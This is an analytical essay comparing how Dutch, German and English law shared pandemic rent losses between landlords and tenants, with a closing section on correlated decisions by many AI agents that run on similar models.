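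Suppose a shop pays €10,000 a month in rent out of fixed costs of €40,000, and is entitled to a grant of €8,000. Rent is a quarter of the fixed costs, so a quarter of the grant, €2,000, counts towards the rent. Turnover has fallen 60%, from €50,000 to €20,000. The reduction is (€10,000 − €2,000) × 60% × 50% = €2,400. The tenant owes €7,600, of which €2,000 comes from the grant and €5,600 from its own money.

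Under the Dutch formula, a shop with no sales and no grant has its rent halved, the same reduction the Dresden court awarded for the days of closure. The two rules differ when a tenant has received a grant. In the earlier example, two closed shops each owed €4,000, and one had a grant of €3,600 towards the rent. The Dutch formula reduces that shop's rent by €200 and its neighbour's by €2,000, so each shop and its landlord share equally the rent not covered by a grant.

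The formula divides only the part of the rent that corresponds to lost trade. The tenant still bears all of its lost profits, so Schmidt's objection that half the rent is not half the loss applies here too. A month's turnover figures also cannot show whether a tenant saved money on stock and staff while sales were low.

### When Dutch judges depart from it

Under paragraph 3.3.3, a judge may divide the loss unequally if reasonableness and fairness require it, for example because of a party's finances or the kind of landlord or tenant it is. According to *Corona en huur* (van Lochem, 2023), a review of decisions up to June 2023, parties who sought an unequal division by arguing that the other side was richer usually failed.

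A landlord did succeed in Haarlem in December 2022, when the judge made the tenant bear 65% of the loss. The landlord was a private investor, and the tenant was a large clothing group whose turnover had fallen by only 16.77% in 2020 and perhaps not at all in 2021. In a note on the case, *Lagere coronakorting omdat onder andere eigen vermogen in 2021 is gestegen*, Korevaar also points to the growth in the tenant's equity during 2021. On the invented lease above, a 65/35 split would cut the reduction from €2,400 to €1,680.

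Other judges had different reasons. One in Amsterdam chose 70/30 to match the ratio of turnover to rent that the parties had in mind when they signed. One in Utrecht made a tenant bear 60% because it had not disclosed its full figures, although it was clearly able to pay.

Parties argued most often about the size of the reduction, and many of those disputes were over the numbers to put into the formula. On the invented lease, each ten percentage points of turnover are worth €400 a month, so it matters which sales count. A judge in The Hague left out H&M's online sales, which went through a Swedish company, but took account of growth across the MediaMarkt group that came partly from online sales. Another judge estimated that half of the extra sales at a Perry Sport shop after it reopened were purchases that customers had postponed. A bowling centre received too small a grant because it had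 entered the wrong code in its application, and the judge calculated its rent as if it had received the right amount.

In Rotterdam, a restaurant lost a fifth of its rent reduction because it had not done enough to adapt, for instance by offering takeaway. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not expect the same of a restaurant that served mainly tourists. In December 2022 the same court was still deciding how to correct a restaurant's turnover and what to do about a provisional grant (Gerechtshof Amsterdam, 2022).

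Even so, van Lochem reports that the number of court cases fell significantly after the Supreme Court's decision, and that landlords and tenants often seemed to reach agreement themselves. The court had intended the formula to help them negotiate, but the formula may not be the only cause, because the restrictions were ending at about the same time.

In August 2022 the Roermond judge refused Heineken itself a reduction because its own turnover did not depend on customers visiting the building. Judges in Rotterdam, Utrecht and Amersfoort thought that a company in Heineken's position could have one. In the Utrecht case, a closed subtenant paid half its rent, and the company between the subtenant and the owner could then deduct a quarter of the rent it owed the owner. If both rents are the same, that company and the owner each lose a quarter of the rent.

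### Stopping enforcement

A moratorium temporarily prevents creditors from enforcing a debt but leaves the debt in place. Section 82 of the *Coronavirus Act 2020* imposed one for business tenancies in England and Wales by barring landlords from forfeiting a lease (ending it and taking back the premises) for unpaid rent. BCLP's *Protection from forfeiture* says the protection began on 26 March 2020 and that a tenant did not have to connect its non-payment with COVID-19. A solvent supermarket could therefore withhold rent without risking forfeiture.

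The protection was due to end on 30 June 2020, but ministers extended it to 30 September through the *Business Tenancies (Protection from Forfeiture: Relevant Period) (Coronavirus) (England) Regulations* (2020), then to the end of the year, and eventually to 25 March 2022. Ordinarily, a landlord who treats a lease as continuing after a breach can lose the right to forfeit for that breach. Under section 82, a landlord could lose that right only by expressly waiving it in writing, so eviction was still possible once the protection ended.

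Landlords could still sue for unpaid rent, which Edwin Coe's *Commercial Lease Forfeiture* described as an alternative to forfeiture. The landlords of Cine-UK, Mecca Bingo and Sports Direct won their claims in April 2021, when section 82 had almost a year left to run. Pinsent Masons reported that further restrictions, on the statutory demands and winding-up petitions that creditors use to push non-paying companies towards insolvency, were due to lapse on 31 March 2022.

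Germany's moratorium was narrower. Under Article 240 section 2 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code, a landlord could not terminate a lease solely because the tenant had failed to pay rent due between 1 April and 30 June 2020, if the tenant gave credible evidence that the failure resulted from the pandemic. The rule applied until 30 June 2022, so tenants had two years after the last covered month to clear the debt before a landlord could terminate over it. As in England, a landlord could sue for the rent in the meantime, and KiK's landlord did so for April 2020.

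Neither moratorium reduced anyone's rent. If the tenant of the invented shop pays nothing for three closed months, it owes €30,000 when it reopens, and clearing this over a year would raise its monthly payment from €10,000 to €12,500. A shop might manage that if its customers return quickly, but if they return slowly it has only postponed its failure, and its landlord has gone without the money in the meantime.

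### Arbitration that neither side could refuse

When section 82 lapsed on 25 March 2022, landlords regained their usual remedies for most arrears. Parliament had passed the *Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022* the day before to deal with arrears from the closures. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, "a significant amount of rent debt" had built up because of both the restrictions on businesses and the measures protecting tenants, which included the moratorium.

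In England and Wales, the Act let either party refer the dispute to an arbitrator without the other's agreement. Landlords and tenants in Scotland and Northern Ireland had only the UK government's *Commercial rent code of practice following the COVID-19 pandemic*, and the government expected them to follow the spirit of that code.

The Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022 covered a tenant's debts only if coronavirus regulations had required at least part of its business or premises to close. A restaurant qualified even if it could sell takeaway. The Act applied to unpaid rent, service charges and interest for a "protected period" that began on 21 March 2020. The period ended when the closures and specific restrictions on that type of business ended, and no later than 18 July 2021 in England or 7 August 2021 in Wales. In England, the period ran to 18 July 2021 for cinemas but only to 29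 March 2021 for outdoor sports, according to a table in CMS's *Update on the Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022 (the "Act")*.

The arbitrator had to dismiss the case unless the tenant's business was viable or would become viable with relief. The Act required arbitrators to consider the tenant's assets and debts, its payment record and the effect of the pandemic, but set no financial threshold. They had to ignore the possibility that the tenant might borrow or restructure.

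An award had to aim to preserve the tenant's business, but only as far as it could do so while keeping the landlord solvent, meaning able to pay its debts as they fell due. Within those limits, the tenant had to pay in full and without delay.

The arbitrator could write off all or part of the debt, reduce the interest, or allow up to 24 months to pay. If both sides' final proposals respected these principles, the arbitrator had to choose the one that fitted them better. If only one did, the arbitrator had to choose that one. This gave both sides a reason to be moderate, since an extreme proposal could lead the arbitrator to choose the opponent's.

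The parties had six months from the day the Act passed to refer a debt to arbitration. Waterfield, in *The Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022*, gives the last day as 23 September 2022, which fits the Act's wording. Landlords regained their ordinary remedies for debts not referred by then. For debts already in arbitration, the moratorium continued until the case and any appeal were over. This moratorium was broader than section 82 because it also stopped landlords from suing for the debt or taking it from the tenant's deposit.

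These rules gave no relief to tenants that could pay the rent or to businesses that would fail anyway. KiK could seek a rent reduction in Germany without being in financial danger, but under the 2022 Act it would probably have owed the full rent. The Act treated the rent as due, as the English courts had, but offered help to tenants who could not afford it.

### The cases that did not come

The government expected 7,500 cases and a need for 1,200 arbitrators, according to CMS Law-Now's *Pandemic arrears first arbitration award finally published* (2022). CoStar's *Billions still owed as Covid 19 rent arbitration scheme nears end* reported that 95% of the 242 respondents to a survey by the Property Litigation Association, which represents about 1,500 specialist solicitors, had made no referrals as the deadline approached. The same article put the unpaid rent only at "billions of pounds", which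 is too vague to show how much of the debt the scheme reached.

Cripps' *Covid rent arbitration* (2022) described a flurry of referrals just before the deadline and a significant number of arbitrations still running in November. By January 2023, Taylor Wessing's *RED alert* (2023) counted ten published awards from Falcon Chambers Arbitration, one of seven approved bodies. If the other six had each published as many, the total would have been 70, less than 1% of the cases the government expected. That is only a rough guide, because some cases were unfinished and others would have settled before an award. The Act allowed ministers to require the approved bodies to report on their cases and awards, but lawyers and journalists took their figures from surveys and published awards.

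Katten, a law firm, suggests the numbers were low partly because landlords had little incentive to start a case, since their usual remedies would return after six months if nobody did. A tenant had to disclose its accounts and pay the arbitration fees in advance, with no certainty of relief. Some parties had surely settled by then, and the prospect of arbitration may have encouraged others to settle. In its code, the government referred to a "small number" of landlords and tenants who had been unable to agree. That is difficult to reconcile with a forecast of 7,500 cases, and even more so with the billions of pounds unpaid six months later.

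The early awards gave tenants little encouragement. Signet, a jeweller, sought relief from £450,000 of arrears on its head office. BCLP's *Like buses… nothing for months then three Covid arrears arbitration awards* (2022) reports that the arbitrator, Gary Cowen, refused. The regulations had closed Signet's shops but not its offices, so the office rent was not a protected debt. Cowen also provisionally ordered Signet to pay the landlord's arbitration costs, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *First arbitration decisions under Commercial Rent (Coronavirus) Act 2022*. The second award in that summary dealt with what counted as a formal proposal. Taylor Wessing's later batch of awards includes one on Nuffield Health, which owed £585,248.29. Its landlord asked for immediate payment in full, Nuffield made no proposal, and the arbitrator ordered it to pay the arrears immediately with further interest.

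A Dutch judge might have been more sympathetic to Signet. Van Lochem describes a tenant who rented a storeroom for the shop next door from a different landlord. No customers visited the storeroom, but an Amsterdam judge allowed a rent reduction because it had lost value to the tenant when the shop suffered. A head office is a less obvious case, since its staff can keep working for shops elsewhere or prepare for reopening. Under the English scheme, however, the only test was whether the regulations had closed the premises or the business carried on there, so the head office's connection with Signet's shops did not matter.

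### Comparing the three

| | Dutch formula | Moratorium | Arbitration under the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Arrived 21 months after the first closures, but quick to apply | In force within days | Began two years after the first closures, and each case took further weeks or months |
| Cost per case | Low if both sides accept the figures | Almost nothing | Arbitrator's fees and each side's own legal costs |
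| Accuracy | Follows lost turnover and grants, but not profit | Takes no account of the tenant's loss | Follows the tenant's ability to pay |
| Who carries the loss meanwhile | Whoever is without the disputed rent | Mostly the landlord | Mostly the landlord |

How accurate each rule is depends on its aim. The invented shop, with its 60% fall in turnover, owes €7,600 for the month under the Dutch formula. Under a moratorium it owes the full €10,000, but later. Under the 2022 Act the amount depends on the tenant. A rich chain owes €10,000 at once, while a single café that would otherwise close might owe €4,000 spread over two years, or the whole sum if a write-off would make the landlord insolvent. The Dutch formula is the most accurate if the aim is to divide the cost of a closure fairly, because two shops with the same losses and grants normally get the same reduction. But it wastes money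 on tenants who would have survived anyway if the aim is to keep as many businesses open as possible.

Arbitration costs the most, relative to the sum at stake, when the debt is small. Under the Act, the party that brought the case paid the fees in advance and usually recovered half of them, but neither side could normally recover its legal costs. This may be worthwhile for a debt of £500,000, but it could easily not be for a hairdresser who owed £6,000. Court proceedings also put tenants off in the Netherlands, where a speaker in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, complained before the Supreme Court's decision that legal costs were stopping businesses from claiming rent reductions they were entitled to. A formula helps these tenants most, because anyone who knows the rent, the grant and the turnover can work out the reduction without a lawyer.

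During a moratorium the landlord in effect lends the tenant the unpaid rent, without choosing to or checking whether the tenant can repay. Section 82 made no exception for landlords with mortgages. A pension fund could wait two years for its money more easily than someone who lived on the rent from one shop. The 2022 Act took the landlord's solvency into account, but only once a case reached an award. A formula alone does not prevent this problem, because until a court fixes the amount, a tenant who pays in full has to claim money back, and one who pays less risks paying too little. But once the formula is public, the two sides usually argue over a few hundred euros of a month's rent rather than all of it.

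The moratorium came first because it could start without anyone examining a lease or a set of accounts. The Dutch formula could have come almost as early if the legislature had enacted it in 2020, because the figures it uses were already in tenants' books and grant applications. Arbitrators needed more time because they had to judge whether each business would survive. Section 28 of the 2022 Act lets ministers apply the scheme again to later closures, but only to those imposed in response to the same virus. Parliament would have to pass new legislation for any other emergency.

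## Should it matter how many contracts fail together?

The Dutch formula and the English arbitration scheme were rules for whole classes of tenants. A judge deciding a single lease without such a rule must first settle whether the other closed shops are relevant, and Schmidt doubted that they are. The number of contracts affected might itself be a reason to treat a tenant differently, or it might only be a sign of something else that matters, such as a shortage of new tenants or of insurance.

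### A risk that nobody priced

The German idea of a general basis, the stable social and economic framework that every contract assumes, suggests an argument for sharing the loss:

1. A landlord and tenant agree the rent on the assumption that ordinary trading conditions will continue.
2. An event that closes a whole country's shops upsets that assumption, and the rent included nothing for it.
3. A contract places a risk on one party only if the parties accepted or priced it.
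4. The lease therefore places this loss on neither party, and neither should bear it alone.

The usual objection is to the third step. A lease can allocate the risk of an outcome whatever its cause, as the European Medicines Agency learned when it had to leave its offices. American law leaves room for the same answer. Dagan and Somech's *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail* (2021) discusses the doctrines that may release a party when a shared belief about the future proves false, "unless the language or the circumstances indicate the contrary".

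The second step is also open to doubt. Johnston (2025), in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, accepts that hardly anyone could have foreseen COVID-19, but points out that tenants sought to be excused because of the closure orders, not the virus. Wars and terrorist attacks also lead governments to restrict businesses, and many contracts list government orders among the events that excuse performance. In *A/R Retail v. Hugo Boss Retail*, the parties had plainly considered who would pay, because their lease excused delays by either side for such reasons but made an exception for money the tenant owed.

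That defeats the argument when the lease is like Hugo Boss's, but it is less convincing when the lease says only that rent is due every quarter. A bare promise to pay does not cover everything that could happen. Henry's promise to pay for the room in Pall Mall had no exceptions either, and the court still released him.

A more serious weakness is that the argument hardly depends on scale. Suppose workmen find a wartime bomb under one florist's shop and the police close it for six months. She and her landlord didn't price this risk into the lease, just as they didn't price in a pandemic, so by the same reasoning they should share the loss, although every other shop in town is open. A recession, by contrast, affects almost everybody, and people who sign long leases know that one will probably come. The number of contracts an event affects is at most evidence about whether the parties had it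 in mind.

One American court treated the breadth of a disruption as evidence of what a contract's words covered. In *JN Contemporary Art v. Phillips Auctioneers* (2022), an auction house had abandoned a sale after New York's closure orders. Its contract excused it for circumstances beyond the parties' control, and the listed examples included natural disaster, fire, war and terrorist attack. The federal appeal court held that the pandemic and the orders were of the same type because they too caused "large-scale societal disruptions". Johnston objects that the contract contained no such category and did not mention government orders. His objection has some force, since a fire may affect only one building.

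### Excusing thousands and enforcing against thousands

Some argue that scale is also a reason to enforce contracts strictly. A ruling that excuses one closed shop from paying rent will help every shop in the same position. Landlords have borrowed against those rents, so the ruling could leave many of them unable to repay their lenders.

Suppose that 1,000 shops each pay £10,000 a month in rent and have to close for three months. The rent at stake is £30 million. If each landlord needs £6,000 a month for loan repayments, halving the rent leaves every one of them £1,000 short each month. But enforcing the leases means each tenant must find £30,000 without any takings. If 400 of them cannot, the landlords may end up with 400 insolvent tenants and many empty shops.

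Refusing to excuse anyone therefore also affects the whole market. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, published a related argument that enforcing a contract uses the power of the state, so freedom of contract cannot be the only principle that guides the law. Whether it does more damage to excuse 1,000 tenants or to enforce their leases depends largely on whether the tenants or the landlords have savings, and a judge can learn very little about that from one tenant's case.

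Johnston has a better argument for enforcement, which does not depend on who has savings. He argues that a contract for future performance protects both sides from the price changes they would face if they waited and dealt at the market price on the day, and that this protection encourages them to invest. Suppose a lease fixes the rent at £10,000 a month, and the market rent turns out to be £14,000 in good years and £6,000 in bad ones. The landlord gives up £4,000 a month in the good years in return for an extra £4,000 in the bad ones. If courts cut the rent to the market level in bad years, the landlord still receives £10,000 in good years but only £6,000 in bad ones. With equal numbers of good and bad years, the average falls from £10,000 to £8,000 a month, and the landlord will want a higher rent from the start.

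On this view, the tenant's case for an excuse is weaker when many contracts fail together. Excusing tenants when a crisis hits everybody removes the landlord's protection just when it is worth most, whereas an excuse for a single flooded shop has little to do with the market rent. Johnston adds that the parties can easily agree to change a strict rule. A tenant who wants an exception can pay for one, and by asking, the tenant alerts the landlord to the risk that it will not perform.

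The argument is strongest against a vague rule that excuses parties in hard times. A rule that reduced rent only while a public order kept the premises closed would be narrower, and landlords could price it into new leases. They could not have priced it into leases signed years earlier, which is a real objection to what the Dutch and German courts did. But parties can bargain in advance only about events that one of them thinks to raise, and Johnston's evidence that parties write clauses about government orders comes from contracts that contain such clauses.

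### A baby show during a polio epidemic

Hoffman and Hwang (2021), in *The Social Cost of Contract*, also want courts to consider people outside the contract, but their argument is about the danger of performing it. Their main example is *Hanford v. Connecticut Fair Association*. Walter Hanford was to supply the babies for a baby show at a fair in September 1916, but the association cancelled because polio was spreading among children. The association could still have held the show, and the contract made its duty to pay unconditional. The court nevertheless refused in 1918 to award damages, because performing the contract would have endangered public health.

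From this and a few similar cases, Hoffman and Hwang argue that courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract, or change its terms, when the danger to the public rises sharply after the parties sign. They distinguish this from frustration because the harm falls on the public. They admit that the cases are few and that some courts enforced dangerous contracts.

A closed cinema cannot use this argument directly, because paying rent does not spread disease. It might argue that collecting rent from every closed business harms the public in a different way, through bankruptcies and lost jobs. But a single baby show could have started an outbreak, whereas one cinema's rent does almost no harm to the wider economy. The damage comes from thousands of payments together, so a judge who excuses one tenant prevents almost none of it unless other judges do the same. Johnston objects to the whole approach,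 arguing that courts have no objective standard for deciding which outside harms count. That is a fair worry about unemployment and empty high streets, but less so about polio, because doctors could describe the danger.

### When sixty tenants leave at once

Judges often hold tenants to their leases because the tenants can pass the premises on to someone else. The Austrian in *Schlesinger* could sublet his flat, and the agency could use the provisions in its lease for assigning or subletting. The Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly in *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944). A Los Angeles dealer had taken a five-year lease for the sole purpose of selling new cars, and a wartime order then banned their sale. The landlord waived the lease's restriction on use and let the dealer sublet or use the site for any legitimate purpose. The court held that the lease still had value and refused to release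 him.

But a right to sublet is worth only what somebody will pay for the space. Suppose a town has 100 identical offices, each let for £100,000 a year to a tenant who may sublet, and ten firms are looking for an office. The table compares one tenant leaving with sixty leaving, assuming the glut lets the ten firms bargain the rent down to £40,000.

| | One tenant leaves | Sixty tenants leave |
|---|---|---|
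| Firms looking for space | 10 | 10 |
| Offices that find a subtenant | 1 | 10 |
| Each leaving tenant's chance of subletting | almost certain | 1 in 6 |
| Yearly rent from a subtenant | about £100,000 | £40,000 |
| Average yearly income for each leaving tenant | about £100,000 | about £6,700 |

The lone tenant loses little beyond an agent's fee and perhaps a few weeks' rent. The sixty tenants together owe £6 million a year and receive £400,000 from subletting. Their leases still have the same subletting clause, but the income from subletting now covers less than 7% of the rent.

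A landlord can answer that this is an ordinary fall in price, a risk the tenant took by signing. Discharging the leases would not fill the offices either. It would leave the landlords with sixty offices, the same ten applicants and the same £5.6 million shortfall. The shortage of applicants may also ease. If the lower rent attracts twenty more firms, half the offices will fill. If it attracts none but ten new firms arrive every year, the last office will fill after five years. That is a quarter of the remaining term for a lease with twenty years left, but all of it for a lease with five.

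A tenant's difficulty in getting out of its lease does not justify moving the whole loss to the landlord, but it does weaken one reason for leaving the loss with the tenant. A judge who says that the tenant still has most of the lease's benefit because it can sublet should ask how much subletting would bring in, which will be less when sixty tenants leave at once. English courts already ask whether illegality has removed substantially all of a party's benefit, so they could consider the number of likely subtenants as part of that inquiry. On Marcus Smith J's reasoning, however, a poor price alone would not frustrate a lease.

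This argument for giving weight to scale has the clearest connection with the individual lease, but the number of failures is only one factor. If sixty tenants leave and eighty firms want space, subletting still works. If a single cinema closes and the law also bans every other permitted use of the building, that cinema cannot sublet. In *Lloyd*, the ban covered every new-car dealer, so a rival dealer was an unlikely subtenant, but other kinds of business could still use the site.

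### Why insurers avoid shared disasters

The English judges told the pandemic tenants that they could have insured themselves. Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance every year of a closure that costs £30,000, and the closures are independent, the insurer will receive an average of ten claims a year, totalling £300,000, and seldom more than twenty. An annual premium of £300 per shop covers the average claims, and a reserve of a few hundred thousand pounds is enough for most bad years.

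Now suppose that the same 1% risk comes from a pandemic. In ninety-nine years out of a hundred nobody claims, and in the other year all 1,000 shops claim, for a total of £30 million. The average is still £300,000 a year, but if the pandemic comes early the insurer will have far too little money, because the claims equal a hundred years of premiums.

Givati, Kaplan and Listokin (2024), in *Excuse 2.0*, rely on this difference to separate economy-wide shocks from local accidents such as fires. A well-known economic test is which party could better have prevented the loss or insured against it. They argue that this test cannot settle pandemic cases, because neither party could prevent the pandemic and private insurers that took on the risk would soon be insolvent. Johnston calls it a misperception that such insurance was unavailable. The English cases partly support him, since the landlords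 of Cine-UK and the other tenants had limited disease cover.

New York courts have not usually excused a party from a contract because insurance was in short supply. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the tenant of a roller-skating rink had promised to keep at least $1 million of liability cover, but a crisis in the insurance market in the mid-1980s left it unable to buy more than $500,000. The court held the tenant to its promise even though the crisis affected the whole market, because a party could be excused only by an event that nobody could have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. Johnston found 195 later New York cases that cited the decision, and only one of them excused a party.

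Even if the tenant could not have bought insurance, that is no reason to make the landlord pay, because the landlord probably could not have bought it either. The loss should instead fall on someone who can spread it over many people and years. American courts faced a similar problem when epidemics closed schools in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In *Dewey v. Union School District* (1880), a Michigan court accepted that closing the schools was wise but still made the district pay its teacher. Hoffman and Hwang quote a leading treatise that defends such decisions because a community can bear the cost more easily than one teacher. A private landlord cannot pass the cost on to taxpayers, so the insurance argument supports government grants to closed businesses rather than making landlords pay.

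### A bargain over an uncertain claim

Givati and his co-authors argue that uncertain law leads the parties to divide each loss themselves. They do not ask courts to divide it. Suppose that a tenant owes £30,000 for three months of closure, and that both sides think a judge is equally likely to award full rent or none. Leaving legal costs aside, the landlord's claim is worth £15,000, and the two should settle for about half the rent. If the tenant has only a 2% chance of winning, the claim is worth £29,400 and the tenant has little to bargain with.

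The settlement also adjusts to the tenant's means without a judge having to examine the tenant's accounts. If the tenant has only £12,000, the landlord can collect no more than that by winning. If the landlord has an even chance of winning, the claim is worth £6,000, so the landlord should accept a small offer. More of the loss then falls on the party that can better afford it, which prevents some bankruptcies.

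Givati and colleagues support this with figures from 2020. New contract cases in 24 American states fell by about 39%, and almost half the retailers in one survey received rent reductions. They do not claim that doubtful law reduced litigation, and their figures do not show that it caused the rent reductions. A landlord whose tenant has £12,000 will settle for about that much even when the law is clear. A landlord in the town with sixty empty offices may also prefer half the rent from a struggling tenant to a one-in-six chance of finding another. *What does Covid-19 teach us about English contract law?* (2024) notes that in Britain the government and other organisations encouraged businesses to co-operate and act in good faith.

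Johnston denies that the law was uncertain. He says American courts almost never excused rent under the general doctrines, whatever the textbooks suggested, and he expects parties to renegotiate under strict rules too. Givati and his co-authors quote two law firms that read the same pandemic cases differently, one saying that most courts left the burden with tenants and the other seeing a trend in the tenants' favour. Johnston is probably right about New York, but a Massachusetts tenant had some reason for hope after *Caffé Nero*.

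Legal uncertainty is also hard to rely on because judgments remove it. Once the Court of Appeal had ruled against Cine-UK, other English tenants with similar leases had much less to bargain with. Courts could preserve the uncertainty only by avoiding clear answers, and a judge would struggle to justify that to the parties to one lease on the ground that it helps the economy.

### One judge and a thousand leases

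A judge usually sees only the two sides' evidence but makes a ruling that others will follow. Casey and Niblett (2021), in *The Limits of Public Contract Law*, think this makes courts bad at solving public crises through contracts. They argue that judges who bring public policy into a contract after the event, with incomplete information, will upset private arrangements for known risks and may harm the policy they want to help. Hwang (2022), in *Comment on The Limits of Public Contract Law*, quotes their conclusion that the costs of this new role for courts "outweigh any likely benefits".

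Judge Beach made a similar objection in his dissent in *Hanford*. He thought medical experts should decide in advance whether an event was too dangerous, not a jury afterwards. Deciding in advance works well when officials act in time. Hoffman and Hwang agree that rules made in advance are usually better, but they are writing about contracts that looked harmless when the parties signed them. If the danger grows later and no regulator has acted, they consider a court the "least bad option".

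Courts can also learn about more than one case, as the Dutch Supreme Court and Dagnall did. Hoffman and Hwang expected American courts to group pandemic claims in large numbers and settle them by formula. The drawback is that individual contracts then matter less. The law firm Covington & Burling warned businesses with insurance claims that a group settlement might pay those with better policies no more than those with much weaker claims. A tenant that had paid extra for a clause suspending rent would have the same complaint if it received the same share as everyone else.

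A legislature can find out how many shops have closed, what landlords owe their lenders and how much the state can spend on grants, but not whether a particular bookseller replaced her lost sales online. Its rules are therefore either crude, as the moratoria were, or need somebody to apply them to the facts. It can also choose remedies that English judges lack. *Frustration v Imprévision, Why Frustration is so 'Frustrating'* argues that automatic discharge undermines the English doctrine of frustration, and asks the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to consider a statute that would let courts rebalance the parties' obligations.

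Such a power could be quite limited. The contract scholar Robert Hillman, whom Hoffman and Hwang credit with the best modern defence of adjusting long-term contracts in court, would let judges change how long a contract lasts but not its other terms. A judge might then add three months to a lease after a three-month closure, without looking into anybody's savings. That would help a tenant that could wait, but not one that needed £30,000 at once.

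Timing matters as much as the choice between courts and Parliament. If Parliament changed the rule during the next closure, landlords could again object that they had agreed their rents under the old rule. If Parliament changed it beforehand and let the parties contract out of the new rule, a landlord who wanted full rent during a closure could ask for it openly, and the tenant could ask for a lower rent in return.

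## Why many AI agents may respond alike to one event

When a thousand tenants close their shops on the same day, some will pay the rent, some will ask for a reduction, and others will stop paying and wait to hear from the landlord. If each tenant left the decision to an AI agent, the responses might be much more alike, because many of the agents would run on the same few models and read the same news.

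*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that pursues a goal set by its user but chooses the means itself, and can change them as new information arrives. When the assumption behind an instruction no longer holds, the agent therefore has to work out what to do instead, and thousands of other agents may be working it out in the same way at the same time.

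### Three causes of similar behaviour

Suppose a thousand cafés each use an agent to order milk every evening, normally 10 litres per café. One night the government bans customers from sitting inside but still allows takeaway coffee. On average, each café now needs 4 litres.

All the agents cut their orders because the ban has changed what every café needs. They would do so even if each ran on different software and had no information about the others. This is mass premise failure, and a smaller order is the right response.

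The agents might also share a model. If that model misreads the ban as covering takeaway, all thousand agents cancel their orders, and a dairy that should have sold 4,000 litres sells none. With a thousand unrelated models, some agents would order too much and others too little, and the total might end up close to 4,000.

Finally, the agents may react to one another. Suppose they can all see the dairy's order book. A few cancel early for their own reasons, others treat the cancellations as evidence that nobody needs milk, and soon most have cancelled. Agents on different models could end up doing the same thing this way, even if they first interpreted the ban differently.

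Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also separate the last two causes in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They use "monoculture collapse" for similar models that fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias" for agents that reinforce each other's errors. The café owners could test which cause applied. If replacing half the models brought the total closer to 4,000 litres, the shared model was at fault. If hiding the order book did so, the agents had been copying each other. After either change, the agents would still order less because of the ban, as they should.

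### How much averaging removes

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how far individual errors cancel out in a group. Its example is a financial market in which each agent's trade has two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. If the price is $100 and the true value is $120, the $20 gap prompts the agent to buy. The remainder is the part of the trade that the gap does not explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a shortage of cash or a market rumour.

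If the agents' remainders are independent, they tend to cancel out. If they are correlated, some of the error stays however many agents there are:

**Variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²**

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder (a measure of how widely it varies), and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' remainders. The correlation is 0 if the remainders are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

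The formula follows from counting pairs. The variance of an average is a sum of N² terms, divided by N². N of those terms pair an agent with itself, and each equals σ². The other N(N − 1) pair two different agents, and they average ρσ². As N grows, pairs of different agents account for almost all the terms, so the variance of the average approaches ρσ².

Ross and colleagues measured a σ² of 0.021 and a floor, ρσ², of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. The table applies the formula to those figures.

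| Number of agents | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Adding nine agents to the first removes nearly half the original variance, and adding another 990 removes only about a twentieth of it. Averaging a thousand of these agents is slightly better than averaging two independent ones, which would give a variance of 0.0105.

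The last row is a prediction, because Ross and colleagues checked the formula on random groups of two to eight models and did not run a thousand agents. They were comparing different models, and a thousand copies of one model would probably be more highly correlated. Their method also removes any constant bias before calculating the variance, so a model that always ordered too little milk could be badly wrong without affecting these figures.

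An appendix to their paper separates the effect of a shared model from that of shared circumstances by dividing the remainder into a part common to one family of models, a part common to every agent and a part specific to each agent. Suppose the variance of 0.021 consists of 0.004 from the model family, 0.006 from shared circumstances and 0.011 from the individual agent. If all the agents come from one family, the floor is 0.010. If they are spread equally over four unrelated families, the family part falls to a quarter, and the floor drops to 0.007. Adding more families cannot bring it below 0.006.

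In the simulated market, the behaviour common to all agents arose mostly because they started with the same cash and holdings. They therefore reached their limits at about the same time, whichever model they used.

### Do better models agree more?

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

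Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Capability on MMLU-Pro, together with whether the two models came from the same company, accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs. Ross and colleagues suggest that better models may pick out the same features of a problem, or that companies train them towards the same kinds of answers, but they did not test either explanation.

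Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. The paper concludes that buying models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlation, but the evidence for this is thin. It lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, although its text reports seven. Whichever model the experiment left out, only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect.

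The trend with capability is also less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs. The weakest model on the list scored 34.7% on MMLU-Pro and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88.0%. A weak model that answers erratically will not agree with the others, and that alone could produce part of the trend. All four companies have since released newer models, which may agree even more, but seven older models are too few to predict this with confidence.

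### Good and bad shared information

Ross and colleagues then put language models into simulated markets for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each market contained agents that all ran on the same model, plus "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

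When the agents received an accurate signal of the value, their similarity did no harm. For all three models tested, tracking error fell as the agents replaced more of the noise traders, and it ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1 once no noise traders were left. The model that traded most aggressively on the gap between price and value did best, because it closed the gap fastest.

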